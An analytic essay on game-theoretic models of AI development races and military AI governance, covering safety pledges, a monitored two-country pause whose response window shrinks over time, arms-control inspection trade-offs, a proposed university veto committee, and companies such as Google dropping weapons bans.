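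### When a pledge is worth joining

The race model comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Developers work through a series of steps towards dominating a field of AI, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. At each step, a developer plays either safe or unsafe. Safe play is slower and costs money, but unsafe play can lead to a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has earned.

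Let p be the probability that a developer that always plays unsafe suffers a disaster, and let unsafe play be 1.5 times as fast as safe play. In a short race, the prize is much larger than anything developers earn along the way. The table gives the resulting payoffs per step, scaled so that two safe developers, who share the prize, get 1 each. If only one developer plays unsafe, it takes the whole prize (2), gets it 1.5 times as fast, and keeps it with probability 1 − p.

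| | Innovation zone (p = 0.2) | Dilemma zone (p = 0.5) | Compliance zone (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both safe** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Safe against an unsafe rival** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Unsafe against a safe rival** | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| **Both unsafe** | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Developers do better if all of them are safe than if all are unsafe when p is above 0.33, and the reverse is true below 0.33. The model assumes that developers tend to copy whoever earns more. Safe play spreads reliably only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires p to be above 0.78. In the dilemma zone, between 0.33 and 0.78, developers move toward unsafe play even though it leaves them all worse off.

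With these payoffs, the game in the dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma up to p = 0.67 and a stag hunt above that. Even in the stag hunt at p = 0.7, a developer should play safe only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will.

A regulator that punished all unsafe play would help in the dilemma zone and change little in the compliance zone, where developers play safe anyway. It would do harm in the innovation zone by pushing developers from 1.2 down to 1. The regulator could avoid this harm by punishing only when p is above 0.33, but nobody is likely to know p that precisely early in a technology's development.

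In the model by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, two developers decide before the race whether to pledge to play safe. The pledge takes effect only if both accept it. Four of the five strategies combine accepting or refusing the pledge with always playing safe or always playing unsafe. A developer using the fifth accepts the pledge, then plays safe if the rival has also accepted and unsafe otherwise. Either the rival or an institution sanctions a developer that breaks a pledge, but not one that never made it.

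*Voluntary safety pledges*, a short summary of the group's work, compares sanctions on broken pledges with the alternatives. Sanctions on all unsafe play reduce it in the dilemma zone but also suppress useful risk-taking in the innovation zone. According to Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, sanctioning only broken pledges gives socially beneficial results in every zone of a short race.

A calculation from the payoffs in the table, which appears in neither paper, shows why. When one developer uses the conditional strategy and p = 0.5, a rival that refuses the pledge gets 0.75, because both then play unsafe. A rival that accepts and keeps the pledge gets 1, while one that accepts and cheats gets 1.5 minus the sanction, so any sanction above 0.5 makes keeping the pledge the better choice. At p = 0.2, two developers that keep a pledge get 1 each, while two that never made one get 1.2. They have no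 reason to sign, so a sanction for breaking the pledge would never apply.

Developers therefore want the pledge exactly when p is above 0.33, where safety becomes better for all of them. The regulator doesn't need to know p, as long as the developers do. The condition in the fifth strategy also matters, because a developer that stayed safe whatever its rival did would let a rival that refused the pledge collect 1.5.

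This argument counts only the developers' gains and losses. Suppose each developer's disaster also imposes a loss of 1 on outsiders. Safe play is then better for developers and outsiders combined when p is above 0.2, but developers still want the pledge only when p is above 0.33. When p is between these values, developers decline to sign and outsiders bear the harm. Much of the harm from military AI falls on civilians, so the freedom to stay out could be the scheme's main weakness.

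### Later work on pledges and races

Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, modelled an institution with a fixed budget for encouraging pledges in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. With a large enough budget, rewarding players that kept their pledges produced more cooperation than punishing players that broke them. Spending part of the budget on rewards for joining produced more still. The payoffs suggest that these rewards help pledging spread. Without them, a player that is alone in being willing to pledge finds no partner and earns the same as everyone else, so others have no reason to copy it. A small reward for willingness gives it an advantage. Players that intend to cheat collect the same reward, so players still need an incentive to comply.

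Another paper from the group, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), models races in which a few developers compete with very many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play then falls under almost all conditions, and so does the need for regulation. Arranging developers on a grid where each has four rivals makes almost no difference, so inequality in the number of rivals matters more than the network itself. If real markets are similarly unequal, sanctions on a handful of central firms might be enough.

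People's responses to risk fit the zones only loosely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Its preregistered comparison found no significant difference in unsafe play between 60% and 90%. Exploratory analyses linked unsafe play to the opponent's moves and found more of it among participants who were behind. If developers behave like this, those who are behind may refuse a pledge that would benefit them. However, people who respond to their rival's moves already do part of what the conditional strategy requires.

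AI models are not yet a good substitute for human participants in such experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven models play the race with two to five players and found no common strategy among them. Models that could recall the rules sometimes lost track of the race or miscalculated payoffs.

### A pause between two states

The pledge calculation assumed that somebody always notices cheating. If the chance of being noticed is one half, the sanction has to be twice as large. Doubling a company's fine is easy enough, but nobody can do the same to a great power. When a state secretly breaks an agreement to pause, the main sanction is that its rival starts racing again. That punishment is more or less fixed, so deterrence depends on how likely the rival is to find out in time.

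Gan works this out in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Two countries consider pausing work on more capable AI while continuing safety research. One leads and the other is six months behind. Each has these payoffs before it pays for monitoring:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting) |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 (undetected breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

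The numbers come from assumptions about what each country values. Surviving is worth 1 and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 90% of 3, minus 0.2, or 2.5. A successful breakout is worth 80% of 5, minus 0.8, or 3.2. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

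Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. With monitoring, a country that advances in secret gets a payoff of 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes development, and 3.2 if the rival doesn't find out in time. The rival's threat to resume is credible because it gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%, when its expected payoff is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. How much monitoring this takes depends on the *response window*, the time a country has to answer a secret advance before it becomes decisive. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so a 32% chance of detection requires findings to arrive at an average rate of 0.032 a month.

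Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times that rate, or 0.86. Before this reduction, cooperation yields 1.5 more than racing, so each country would accept a rate of up to 0.056. The minimum rate is below this maximum, so an agreement is possible. It is not guaranteed, because racing remains an equilibrium even after both countries have accepted the monitoring.

A breakout at this minimum still has a 68% chance of success. Deterrence here means only that cheating is no better than complying on average, for a risk-neutral government whose payoffs the other side has judged correctly. If the follower secretly values control at 5 instead of 4, the same formulas give it 2.95 for complying and 3.14 for cheating, so it would cheat and probably succeed.

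In this example, reducing a breakout's chance of success to 10% would require 0.19 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, which is more than it gains from cooperation. If both countries spent that entire gain on monitoring, a breakout at the start would still succeed 51% of the time.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

Both countries stop advancing their AI during the pause, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause therefore has much more computing power than one that starts on the first day, and it needs less time to catch up with the leader. This shortens the response window as the pause goes on, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

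| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9 the window falls to 6.9 months, and deterring a breakout costs as much as the countries gain by cooperating. After that, they would rather race for a payoff of 1.0 than keep paying for deterrence, even though inspectors could still do the job at month 24.

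The follower is only six months behind, but the window starts at 12 months because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to copy as it closes in on a paused leader. A follower with the leader's computing power and no need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months, in which case no agreement could start at the baseline cost of monitoring. Nearly equal rivals therefore need cheaper monitoring to reach an agreement.

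The date when cooperation fails also depends on other assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to resume development after a finding, cooperation fails at month 10.9. If, under the agreement, the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader and lets inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5.

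A more dangerous race doesn't necessarily make cooperation easier. Gan's simulated race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, twice the figure in the payoffs above. At that risk, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to resume is not credible and no monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research. Cooperation is then possible until month 10.4, but the countries would first have to get through those six months without it.

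The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes on schedule and still finishes first. The clock therefore applies only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival's defences. If all that matters is who finishes first, a follower has much less to gain by cheating.

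### Limits in one country only

In Gan's simulations, a government that gives up on an agreement and restrains only its own developers can raise the global risk of catastrophe. One rule slows the leader whenever its monthly risk of catastrophe would exceed a ceiling. This lowers the risk from the leader's AI from 75% to 65% when the leader is considered alone, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97% when the follower is racing. Requiring developers to do their research with older models lowers the leader's own risk to 68% but raises the global risk to 87%.

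Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up, so there are two dangerous programmes instead of one.

A limit that spreads the delay more evenly does better. If the leader puts 5% of its computing power into capability research and 25% into safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, almost as far as a 12-month pause by both countries (27%). But by then the follower has caught up, and the leader cannot pause for longer without losing its lead. Two countries that pause together can keep pausing, and after 36 months the risk falls to 2.3%.

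These results depend on Gan's assumption that all danger stops when one country finishes the race, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. If the other programme continues and stays dangerous, the risk is 99% both in a full-speed race and under the risk ceiling. The ceiling then does no harm, but only because the risk is already almost as high as it can be. The leader's 12-month pause also becomes nearly useless, since the risk is still 94%.

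### What else the inspectors learn

In Gan's game, the only cost of monitoring is money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat that cost as negligible and argue that the real problem is what inspections reveal, because an inspector who visits a base to look for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

In their model, inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness, and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible, even if both states would benefit from one. Without this conflict between transparency and security, states could always agree on enough monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat.

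Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it obstructed them because it expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein's regime. The obstruction kept other governments suspicious and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit battleships, which each power's own intelligence services could count. They reached no comparable agreement on land and air forces, which would have required inspections.

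Gan acknowledges that the game leaves out the harm transparency does to security. In the simplest case, this harm would add to the cost of monitoring and, by Gan's formulas, shorten the agreement. If the harm from exposed secrets equaled 29% of each country's monitoring cost, cooperation would end at about month 11 instead of month 19. If it exceeded 74%, no agreement could start.

Coe and Vaynman argue that secrets one side loses give the other an opportunity, which the analysis above leaves out. Suppose that what a country learns from inspections raises its payoff from a successful breakout from 3.2 to 3.6. Deterring a breakout at the start then takes 0.046 findings a month instead of 0.032, and cooperation lasts about seven months. If the payoff rises above about 3.9, no agreement can start. More inspections would normally strengthen deterrence, but here they also make a breakout more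 tempting. Inspection methods that reveal less might solve this problem, but cheaper inspectors would not.

### Monitoring training runs and monitoring military uses

Gan's agreement limits the development of more capable AI, which takes a great deal of computing power. Most verification proposals rely on this need for computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how to locate computing hardware, check that known hardware is not running a large training run, and confirm that evaluations of a model are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers the use of thousands of chips for months at a time. It includes military limits among the rules that such monitoring could support, but deliberately excludes smaller-scale activity.

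Many military uses of AI need little computing power. Adapting an existing model to pick out targets in drone footage may take few chips, and running it on a drone takes fewer still. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Weapons work is small and quick and could take place at many military bases, so verifying a ban on it would mean letting inspectors into all of them. Using an AI model in a weapon is more like building the bomb, while training a frontier model is more like producing the material.

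*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 weapons technologies and finds that two features made agreements especially hard to reach. First, outsiders cannot easily tell military from civilian uses. Second, the technology is so widespread in a country's armed forces and economy that inspections would expose many other secrets. Nuclear technology has only the first feature, which helps explain why states accept inspectors in their reactors. Cyber weapons and drones have both, and Vaynman and Volpe expect the same of AI. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

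A pause in AI training would be easier to verify than limits on military use. A large data centre is easier to find than a piece of software, and states could keep the clusters they open to inspectors separate from their military networks. Inspectors would then see fewer secrets, but they would also see less of what the armed forces do with AI. Separating the clusters would therefore make limits on military use harder to verify, even as it made a pause in training easier to verify.

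*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more hopeful. It proposes that participating countries jointly monitor the computing power that goes into military AI, on the hypothesis that computing power tracks specific risks more closely in military systems than in AI generally. If so, limiting computing power would also limit those risks. The hypothesis still needs testing, and one reason to doubt it is that even a small model can do great harm if it misidentifies civilians.

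Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities and monitor the effects of that behaviour. But a state would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done. This delay would defeat an agreement meant to prevent a decisive breakout, but it may be tolerable for a rule that a rival could break many times without winning, because the threat of retaliation can help deter repeated violations.

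The behaviour also has to be visible to outsiders. A state can tell that an uncrewed vessel came too close to its fleet, so the two sides could make a rule about that. It usually cannot tell whether a person approved a strike or software chose the target, because the damage looks the same either way. Domestic surveillance is even harder to police by treaty, because foreign governments would rarely see it and might not care. The developer may be the only outsider able to notice it, and only while the model runs on servers the developer controls.

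## What a binding veto changes

Foreign governments can rarely check how an army uses AI to choose targets, but the university that developed the targeting software could have refused to license it. Sahoo and colleagues want universities, research funders and the repositories that host AI models to hold a binding veto over such transfers. They claim that a veto would increase restraint where voluntary commitments have failed.

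### How the original model treats a veto

Without a veto, the actors in the model settle at a restraint level of 0.15, where 1 is full restraint. With a veto, they no longer choose their level. An equation sets it equal to the level the veto enforces, so a veto enforced at 0.8 produces restraint of 0.8. The model therefore assumes the veto's effect on restraint and cannot test it. Taken literally, the equation also implies that a veto enforced at 0.1 would lower restraint from 0.15 to 0.1. The paper lists a shared cost of running the veto among its default values, but none of its equations uses that cost.

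The paper opens with a short logical argument that has a similar gap. One premise is that militarisation does not happen if an institution has a veto and has identified a credible risk. The conclusion is that militarisation is much less likely with a veto than without one. That conclusion follows only if institutions identify most of the risks. If they recognise only one in five dangerous projects, a veto can stop at most a fifth of those projects.

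The paper then calculates the harm to communities as

H = 100(1 − D × e × r)

where D is the thoroughness of ethics review, e is enforceability and r is restraint, all between 0 and 1. Harm is 100 if nobody intervenes effectively. Without a veto, enforceability falls as more actors share responsibility for a project. For n actors it is 0.95ⁿ⁻¹/n, because each bears 1/n of the responsibility and each of the others coordinates with probability 0.95. Six actors have an enforceability of 0.129. With full ethics review and restraint of 0.15, harm is about 98. With a veto, the paper sets enforceability to 1, and a veto enforced at 0.8 reduces harm to 20.

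That comparison changes two things at once. The same formula can separate them:

| | Restraint 0.15 | Restraint 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforceability 0.129 (six actors, no veto)** | 98 | 90 |
| **Enforceability 1 (assumed for a veto)** | 85 | 20 |

Higher restraint alone removes 8 points of harm and perfect enforceability alone removes 13, but together they remove 78 because the formula multiplies them. Averaged over the two possible orders of adding them, perfect enforceability accounts for 41 points and restraint for 37. So slightly more than half of the veto's apparent benefit comes from assuming that it is never bypassed. If enforceability were 0.5, harm would be 60.

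The starting figure of 98 for harm without a veto is also doubtful, because the formula includes only one actor's sixth of the responsibility. Adding up all six shares gives an enforceability of 0.774 and reduces that harm to 88.

### A veto as a minimum level of restraint

An analysis of what a veto does has to let the actors respond to it. A veto holder can refuse a proposal but usually cannot write it. In *Veto Players*, a theory of how political institutions affect policy, Tsebelis (2002) calls whoever makes take-it-or-leave-it proposals the agenda setter. The agenda setter picks the version it likes best among those the others will accept. A university office that wants licensing revenue would therefore offer the least restrictive licence that the veto committee would approve. This makes it reasonable to model a veto as a floor, a minimum level of restraint that actors may exceed.

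The following calculations use the payoff function and default values from the paper by Sahoo and colleagues, but do not appear in it. A restraint floor below 0.15 changes nothing, because the actors already choose more restraint than it requires. With a floor above 0.15, every actor would prefer less restraint, so each chooses exactly the floor. If all of them hold restraint r, each gets a payoff of 1.1r − 1.4r². The harm column assumes full ethics review and perfect enforceability.

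| Floor for every actor | Payoff to each | Most an actor could gain by cheating | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.134 | 0 | 85 |
| 0.3 | 0.204 | 0.038 | 70 |
| 0.393 | 0.216 | 0.098 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 50 |
| 0.636 | 0.134 | 0.375 | 36 |
| 0.8 | −0.016 | 0.656 | 20 |
| 1 | −0.300 | 1.100 | 0 |

Any common floor between 0.15 and 0.636 makes all the actors better off than without a veto, and they gain most at 0.393. They might therefore ask for such a rule themselves. Raising the floor from 0.393 to 0.5 reduces each actor's gain by only 0.016 and removes another 11 points of harm.

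At 0.8, the level in the paper's comparison, each actor is 0.15 worse off than with no veto, and even slightly worse off than if nobody had any restraint. A veto at this level would have organised opponents from the start, and its designers would have to expect lobbying, lawsuits and attempts to fill the committee with friendly members.

The floor could still be worth having, because people outside the game bear the harm. Sahoo and colleagues don't put harm and payoffs on a common scale, so their model cannot rank the floors for society as a whole. Suppose there are two actors and removing all 100 points of harm would be worth V to outsiders. A floor of 0.8 is better overall than no veto if V is above about 0.38, and it is the best possible floor if V is 2.28. Although 2.28 is more than ten times what an actor earns at 0.393, it may be a modest value to place on other people's lives.

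### What makes a veto binding

A veto removes an option only from actors that ask for permission. An actor that transfers a model in secret keeps the option but risks being caught. The veto binds only if the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. At a floor of 0.393, an actor that secretly drops all restraint gains 0.098. If it has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty must be above 0.49, more than twice what an honest actor earns.

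Raising the floor from 0.393 to 0.8 makes the gain from cheating nearly seven times as large, so the penalty or the chance of detection has to rise by the same factor. A strict veto therefore needs much better policing than a moderate one, and the actors it governs are less willing to help. At 0.393, each actor wants its rivals monitored closely and has reason to report them, but at 0.8 they would all prefer no monitoring.

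### When the veto covers only some actors

Suppose there are two rivals, A and B, and the veto binds only A, raising its restraint from 0.15 to 0.3. B responds by reducing its own restraint from 0.15 to 0.05, which cancels two thirds of A's increase. A's payoff falls from 0.134 to 0.064, while B's rises to 0.242. If only one university adopted a veto committee, it would be in A's position.

A stricter veto over A leaks a smaller share of the restraint it adds, because B has no restraint left to give up once A's reaches 0.375. Any restraint A adds beyond that point is a net gain. With A at 0.8, only 23% leaks. But A's payoff is then −0.144 and B's is 0.640, so A has even more reason to escape the veto.

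Wider coverage is the better remedy. Among six actors, a veto that binds one of them at 0.3 loses 43% to leakage, while a veto that binds five loses 13%. The covered actors can benefit before everyone joins. If the veto binds three of the six at 0.3, each of the three gets 0.138, slightly more than the 0.134 it had with no veto. With five covered, each covered actor gets 0.176. An actor still does better outside the group than in it, so members must not be free to leave.

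These results depend on restraint levels being strategic substitutes. In the earlier variant, where they are complements with a tipping point at 0.75, a veto that binds only A at 0.8 leads both actors to full restraint, and A would soon continue without the veto. A veto at 0.7, below the tipping point, raises B's restraint almost to A's level, but neither actor would stay there if the veto were removed.

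The difference between complements and substitutes matters most for a temporary veto, such as a moratorium. With complements, both actors could remain at full restraint after a two-year floor of 0.8 expired, but would fall to zero after a floor of 0.7. With substitutes, no temporary floor has a lasting effect. If a common floor of 0.393 ended and both actors responded at the same time, they would fall to zero, rebound to 0.25 and settle back at 0.15. With complements, a government that forced both actors below 0.75 during a war could also end their restraint permanently, even if it later withdrew the order.

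Nobody has measured which case applies to military AI, so a moratorium would rest on an untested assumption about which one does. Even with complements, actors in the variant would return to zero restraint under the paper's own values for reputation and cost, whatever the floor had been.

### Which of the precedents are vetoes

Sahoo and colleagues argue that vetoes already work in three other fields: medical research, nuclear energy and the export of sensitive technology.

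Research ethics boards come closest to holding a binding veto. Under the American rules in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), a board can refuse any study it reviews, and approval normally requires a majority of the members present. The board can also halt a study that has caused unexpected serious harm. Officials of the university or hospital may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not approved, so the board's veto binds the institution.

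But its scope is narrow. Under the rules, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from research. A board could stop a trial that endangered the soldiers testing a targeting system, but it could not object that the system would later endanger civilians. The rules also exclude operational activities in support of defence and intelligence, and each agency determines which activities those are. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the boards have no authority over dual-use risks, meaning risks from research with both civilian and military uses. The precedent shows that institutions will accept a committee's refusal when their federal funding depends on doing so, but not that they would accept a refusal aimed at the government that provides the funding.

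The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect sites, count nuclear material and declare that a state has broken its obligations, but it has no veto because it cannot stop the state from enriching uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, inspectors must report violations to the director-general, who must report them to the agency's board, which must report them to the UN Security Council if it agrees. The board's own powers are limited, so enforcement is mainly up to the Council. In the terms used above, inspectors supply the chance of detection but leave the penalty to other governments.

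Iran shows how both can fail. It has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and Western governments were still demanding access in November 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Before the bombing, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Iran denies wanting a bomb, but nobody outside the country can now confirm where the uranium is. In September 2026, the IAEA board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) describes the move as largely symbolic because Russia and China, Iran's allies, can veto sanctions.

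Sahoo and colleagues call the consequences of nuclear violations automatic, but also note that Security Council members can shield their allies. Their stronger evidence is that nine states have nuclear weapons today, while some forecasts expected 20 to 30 by the 1980s. Inspections probably contributed, but so did alliances that protected states without their own nuclear weapons.

Export licensing gives the government a true veto over companies. A company cannot legally ship a controlled product without a licence, and a wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison. But the government uses this veto to keep technology from foreign rivals, and has no reason to refuse a sale to its own armed forces. Export controls are therefore a precedent for how to administer a veto, such as through lists of controlled items and checks on the final user, but a much weaker precedent for restraint in a country's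 own military.

During the Cold War, members of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) could veto one another's exports to the Soviet bloc, but members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, have no such veto. According to the Arms Control Association, if one member has recently refused a sensitive sale, another can still make an essentially identical one, though it should report the sale.

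In the mid to late 1990s, the United States refused nearly half of the licence applications to export machine tools to Chinese users, while European governments approved almost all of theirs, according to American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure*. The magazine, which speaks for an industry that lost sales, concludes that China got all the advanced tools it needed. This is competitive displacement. It would be leakage only if stricter American licensing had made European governments more permissive, and the approval rates don't show that.

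### The proposed committee

Sahoo and colleagues sketch a veto committee for universities, made up of three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two representatives of affected communities and a lawyer. A veto would require five of the eight votes. The committee would act only on risks defined in advance, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control or mass surveillance of ethnic minorities. Researchers could appeal to a separate board, and the committee would review every veto once a year. Funders could make such committees a condition of their grants, as the US government already does with ethics boards.

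Elsewhere the paper says that affected communities should be able to block projects and should control the veto bodies, but two votes out of eight do not give them that power. Because a tied vote lets the project proceed, they would need three allies for every veto, and the three researchers and the lawyer could prevent one by voting together. On a medical ethics board, by contrast, a tie means the study does not go ahead.

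The deadline rule works in the same direction. When a university receives a defence grant, the committee has 30 days to decide, and "failure to reach decision defaults to permission." Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 dangerous grants arrive, and the committee decides on 70 in time and refuses 80% of those. It stops 56 and lets 44 through, 30 of them without a decision. If a missed deadline meant refusal, it would stop 86.

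The permissive rule, which lets a project proceed if the committee does not vote in time, protects researchers from a committee that blocks work by never meeting. But it also means that anyone who wants a grant approved can benefit from delaying the vote, for instance by sending the committee an incomplete file or keeping its staff too small. A compromise would be to hold back only projects that clearly meet a predefined trigger until the committee votes, and to let the rest proceed after 30 days.

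One of the sample triggers would be easy to avoid. It covers research with a direct application to autonomous weapons, but only if a defence agency funded it, a defence organisation has approached the researcher about using it, or the publication discusses weapons. A researcher with civilian funding who had not been approached and left weapons out of the paper would not activate the trigger, even if an army was the most likely user.

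The paper is also inconsistent about publication. Its design principles limit the veto to transfer and deployment and leave researchers free to publish, but a sample rule for funders requires review before publication. A veto that covers publication makes the committee a censor, while one that doesn't lets armies use whatever they can rebuild from the published work. The narrower veto, which leaves out publication, is easier to defend. It would work best for what is hard to reproduce from a paper, such as the weights of a large model or the continuing help of the people who built it.

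The university might also be able to override the committee. The paper proposes writing protection from administrators into the university's governing documents, but a university that can adopt such a rule can usually repeal it. A condition imposed by an outside funder is harder to escape. But the paper's list of funders includes DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which would have to finance a committee with the power to keep the results from the Pentagon.

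### Capture, delay and legitimacy

A government could take over a veto committee and use it to suppress research into its own wrongdoing. Sahoo and colleagues accept this risk and propose narrow triggers, mixed membership, public records, appeals and yearly review as safeguards. They add that the alternative is no governance at all, with "certainty of ongoing militarization".

These safeguards mainly prevent the committee from blocking too much research, but it could also block too little because the university wants the grants. Hostile members need five votes to impose an improper veto but only four to prevent a proper one. The sample appeals procedure lets researchers challenge a refusal but gives communities no equivalent way to challenge an approval. Capture by the host university is therefore easier than capture by people who want to block too much, and the safeguards do little to prevent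 it. Letting communities appeal approvals would help.

Critics fear that vetoes would slow research, but the paper replies that a review would take 30 to 60 days in projects that last for years, and that most AI research would never need one. This is convincing for a university laboratory. A company updating a model that the military uses every day would find a 60-day wait much harder to accept. The paper also says that the burden would be fair if every researcher faced it. That is true, but universal coverage is the hardest part to achieve, and without it, slower institutions lose work to faster ones.

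The question of who gave the committee its authority is harder. Sahoo and colleagues propose elections or open appointments, fixed terms, public meetings and a home in democratic institutions, which they take to include universities. Voters who elected a government to run their country's defence might still object when eight people at a university refuse to supply it. But the weapons will rarely be used against those voters. A family living under foreign drones has no vote in the country that sends them, and a seat on the committee might be its only say. These proposals would make a committee more accountable to researchers and communities, but they don't settle whose wishes should prevail when an elected government disagrees.

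### A veto protects whatever is already in place

Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes they can all accept. He takes no position on whether this stability is good, since that depends on whether one likes the status quo.

By this definition, a medical ethics board is a veto player, because a study cannot begin without its approval. The proposed university committee is a weaker kind of veto player, because a project with a defence grant can go ahead if the committee misses its deadline. Tsebelis notes that "default outcome" would be a more exact term than "status quo", and here the default outcome is permission.

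A veto over transfers preserves restraint because nothing moves until the holder agrees, but a veto over rules can reduce it. In the earlier game with identical actors and no floor, restraint is 0.15, and the actors would accept any common floor up to 0.636. Suppose a civil-rights group and a defence ministry must also agree. The group wants a floor of 0.8, the ministry wants 0.2, and each prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. The ministry will reject anything above about 0.25, so that is the highest floor they can all agree on, even though everyone else would prefer 0.393.

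If a floor of 0.393 had already existed, the same three parties would have kept it, because the ministry would refuse to raise it and the group would refuse to lower it. Only the starting point differs between the two cases. Those who want restraint should therefore try to establish a rule before its opponents gain a veto over it, and should be wary of adding veto players while there is no rule to protect.

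Any COCOM member could keep an existing restriction in place by vetoing the removal of a technology from the control lists. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, any member could also block a new restriction by vetoing an addition. Russia and China have this second power over sanctions on Iran, and consensus rules give it to every state in many weapons talks.

The same reasoning applies to a single AI system over time. Before an army adopts the system, the default is to do without it, and a committee can preserve that default by withholding approval. Once soldiers depend on the system, continued use is the default, and withdrawing it takes a new decision, which the army and its supplier may be able to block. Medical ethics boards partly avoid this problem because they can suspend a study already under way. A committee for military AI would need a similar power over systems in use, and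 could exercise it only if the committee still controlled something the army needed, such as server access or the next update.

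## How limits on military AI have fared among companies and states

AI companies already hold some of that power, because armed forces use many of their AI systems through servers that the companies or their partners run. Since 2018 several companies have limited what the military may do with their products, and governments have signed declarations about their own forces' use of AI. These episodes are a rough test of the game-theoretic models. When a company limited military use, a rival may have taken the lost business, as the payoff function of Sahoo and colleagues predicts, or adopted the same limit, as in the variant where restraint spreads. But companies and governments also adopt or drop limits because of elections, staff revolts or new beliefs about the technology, which the models leave out.

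### Google and OpenAI drop their bans

When Google's employees learned in 2018 that the company was analysing drone footage for Project Maven, thousands signed a petition and some prominent engineers resigned (Online Clipboard, 2026). Google did not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

Palantir took over Google's work, so the Pentagon lost little. This was competitive displacement rather than leakage, because Palantir had no ban of its own to relax. Google's largest rivals, Microsoft and Amazon, did not follow its example. Both said in October 2018 that they would keep working for the Pentagon.

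Google kept its ban for more than six years without any outside enforcement. Staff pressure is the most likely reason, since skilled engineers were hard to replace and military contracts were a tiny part of Google's business. But the company moved closer to the military well before the ban ended, and by December 2022 it was one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

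Google removed its ban on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that countries were competing globally for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. This is an arms-race argument, but the timing also fits other explanations. Donald Trump had returned to office two weeks earlier, and language models had made AI far more useful to armed forces than it had been in 2018.

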